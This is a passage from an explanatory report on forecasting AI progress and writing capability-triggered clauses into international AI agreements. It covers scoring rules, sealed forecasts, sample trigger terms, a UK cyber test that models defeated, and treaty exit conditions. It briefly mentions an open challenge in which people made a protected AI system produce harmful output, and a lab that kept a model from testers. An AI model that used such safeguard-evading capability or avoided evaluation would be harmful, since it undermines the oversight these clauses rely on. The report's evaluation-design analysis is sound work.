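Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

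Forecasters get their best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The second term is the penalty for exaggerating, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. An official who believes there is a 30% chance of a dangerous model within a year, but says 70% to hurry the other side, can expect to score 0.37 instead of 0.21. That won't deter someone who expects a large concession in return and will be in another job when the forecast is scored, but it matters more to institutes that want people to believe their next forecast.

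When the estimate is a date, each party can state the probability that the event will have happened by each of several deadlines. In this hypothetical case, the event is a model completing half of an agreed set of 160-hour software tasks.

| Deadline | A's probability | B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 20% | 5% |
| December 2027 | 45% | 15% |
| June 2028 | 70% | 30% |
| December 2028 | 85% | 50% |
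| Average score if it happens in March 2028 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Average score if it hasn't happened by the end of 2028 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Both parties learn something by June 2027, before the last deadline. But all four deadlines concern the same event, so a good average score across them is closer to one successful prediction than to four.

Registering forecasts in advance stops parties from revising them later. A government that doesn't want to reveal its forecast during the talks could register it in sealed form by publishing a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from the document, and releasing the document after the deadline. Anyone could then recompute the code to check whether the text had been changed. A government could cheat by sealing several forecasts and opening only the best, so the rules would have to require it to open them all.

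AI forecasts have a poor record so far. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave it an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The two forecasts' Brier scores, 0.84 and 0.95, look similarly bad, although the experts had thought the event almost four times as likely as the superforecasters had. A logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by −ln(*p*) when an event given probability *p* happens, separates them more clearly, at 2.5 and 3.8, so negotiators who care about unlikely disasters may prefer it.

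The AI Futures Project at first erred in the other direction, by predicting progress that was too fast. When it graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development the scenario placed two years away would take about three. By November 2026, however, the group judged AI research to be ahead of the scenario. If METR's finding holds, Daniel Kokotajlo's 4% forecast of such an acceleration scores 0.92. The first verdict covers a range of measures in 2025, while the second covers the speed of research a year later. The group graded itself both times, and a sceptical government would give more weight to an outside grader.

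These results give negotiators a reason to distrust any date predicted with confidence, even by forecasters who were right last time. They don't show which forecast to use now, but the parties can sometimes negotiate without choosing one.

### Terms that depend on a later result

A contingent term is a clause whose obligations depend on a later, observable result. Most of the recent promises about AI depend only on dates. For example, companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The deadline does not depend on what their models can do.

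A contingent term lets parties with different forecasts sign the same text. Suppose party A sees a 70% chance of a dangerous cyber capability within a year and party B sees 20%. Each would lose 4 units of value by slowing down. If the capability arrives, having slowed down saves each of them 10 units, and otherwise it saves nothing. If they wait for proof before slowing down, the saving falls to 8 because they start late.

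| Proposal | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down now | 0.7 × 10 − 4 = +3 | 0.2 × 10 − 4 = −2 |
| Slow down only if the capability appears | 0.7 × (8 − 4) = +2.8 | 0.2 × (8 − 4) = +0.8 |

B rejects an immediate slowdown but gains from the contingent one, and A gives up very little by accepting it. They don't have to agree on the probability. The clause also tests sincerity to some extent. If B says the danger is remote, it should expect to give up little by making the promise, so a refusal suggests either that B doesn't believe its own estimate or that it distrusts the test.

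A contingent term can't settle a dispute over values. If B thought the saving was worth only 3 units even when the danger was real, it would refuse to slow down whatever the trigger.

In practice, a clause might contain these terms:

- Trigger: a model from either country completes a simulated attack on a company network in at least 6 of 12 attempts.
- Test: an unpublished network that experts from both countries build together, with a fixed token budget, the model's safeguards off and no internet connection.
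- Tester: a joint team, which tests open-weight models anywhere and closed models in their home country. It tests each laboratory's most capable model every three months, released or not.
- Obligation: within 30 days of the trigger, both countries keep training runs below an agreed size for six months.
- Review date: 1 December 2027, when the clause lapses unless both sides renew it and agree on a new test.

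A capability triggers the obligation, but the obligation concerns computing power because inspectors are more likely to be able to check that. Harack and colleagues think even this would be hard to verify today, so a first version might only delay public releases. Outsiders can see whether a company has released a model, but not how it uses the model internally.

### How contingent terms fail

A test by UK AISI shows how a capability estimate can be wrong. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The older GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of its uninterrupted attempts.

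If the clause had used Zero Energy as its agreed test, the result would have led straight to a legal dispute. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the testers mistakenly started both models further inside the network than intended, though without login credentials. A country that wanted to avoid the obligation would say the test was void, while its rival would say that the models had still taken over a hardened network on their own. The clause should therefore state what happens after a faulty test, for example that the team repeats it within 30 days and the obligation applies in the meantime.

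Chance can cause disputes even when the tests are run properly. A model that truly succeeds 30% of the time has about a 12% chance of reaching at least 6 successes in 12 attempts. If the team tests it every quarter for a year, the chance of at least one false trigger is about 39%. A model with a true success rate of 60% would fail to set off the trigger in 16% of tests. More attempts would reduce both errors. At Zero Energy's median cost of $168 for a run by GPT-6.2 Astra, a hundred attempts would cost less than $20,000, so there is little reason to stop at 12.

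Parties can also game the terms. A laboratory might finish its strongest model just after the quarterly test, or declare that a more capable one is still unfinished. The incentives reverse when a good result would lift a restriction. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet such a condition whether or not the danger has passed. He describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the test became an open challenge, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that lifted restrictions based on the first result would have done so too early.

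Someone who wants the restriction to stay can cheat too. Finke points out that if the limit rises only after a year without serious AI incidents, they could cause an incident on purpose.

Late results may be the hardest problem. Under the sample clause, a model could exist for three months before its test, a dispute might add two months, and the obligation would start a month after that. Time horizons would nearly triple in those six months with a doubling time of four months, and quadruple with METR's 89 days. In the example with A and B, the clause stops being worthwhile for either side once delay reduces the saving from 8 units to 4. Independent evaluation can be slow even without a dispute. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 had been out for 15 weeks when Concordia published its results, if the number in the model's name is a release date, as it was for the April version.

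A lower threshold won't necessarily give more warning. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy on every attempt, and its successor passed every attempt it finished, so a trigger at 2 successes would have gone off at the same time as one at 10. An easier test, on which models succeed months earlier, would be safer. France's AI evaluation institute recommends first working out which results would change the next decision, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Following this advice, the parties would decide how much time they need to respond and then look for a test that gives them that much.

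The test may also never take place, as when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from British testers. If a missing result has no consequence, a country can avoid the trigger by refusing testers access. The clause could treat a missed test as a positive result after a short grace period.

### Ending an agreement

Parties with different forecasts also have to agree on when a restriction should end. Finke studied this for a hypothetical treaty in which the NATO countries and China limit the computing power used to train AI. The arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed offered little guidance, because none listed conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set rules for countries that want to leave early.

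He compares several kinds of condition. The ratings are his own judgements.

| Condition for relaxing or leaving | Does it track the real risk? | Can everyone tell when it is met? | Does it leave countries free to choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| Withdrawal after "extraordinary events" | Low | Low | High |

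Sufficient research progress is the condition that best tracks the risk, but it is harder to verify than a date because countries can disagree about whether it has been met. Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice of conditions. The limit would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

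Five years is a long time to leave the conditions open. Finke accepts that a limit on computing power wouldn't stop progress, because algorithms and data would keep improving. The limit would therefore probably weaken while the organisation was still deciding what should replace it. The sample clause avoids this by setting a review after about a year, but the parties would have to renegotiate much more often.

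Finke would also let a country withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the treaty suddenly obtained enough chips to compete, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. He would drop the clause if no such outsider existed. The United States used a clause of this kind to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many countries still reject North Korea's use of one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

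The notice period also affects the American lead over China, which Finke assumes is about seven months. If China gave notice and used the four months to prepare a large training run, it might erase more than half of that lead before American laboratories were free to respond. If the lead were really four months, China might erase all of it. A government that isn't sure which figure is right has good reason to ask for a shorter notice period, or for inspections that continue until the last day.
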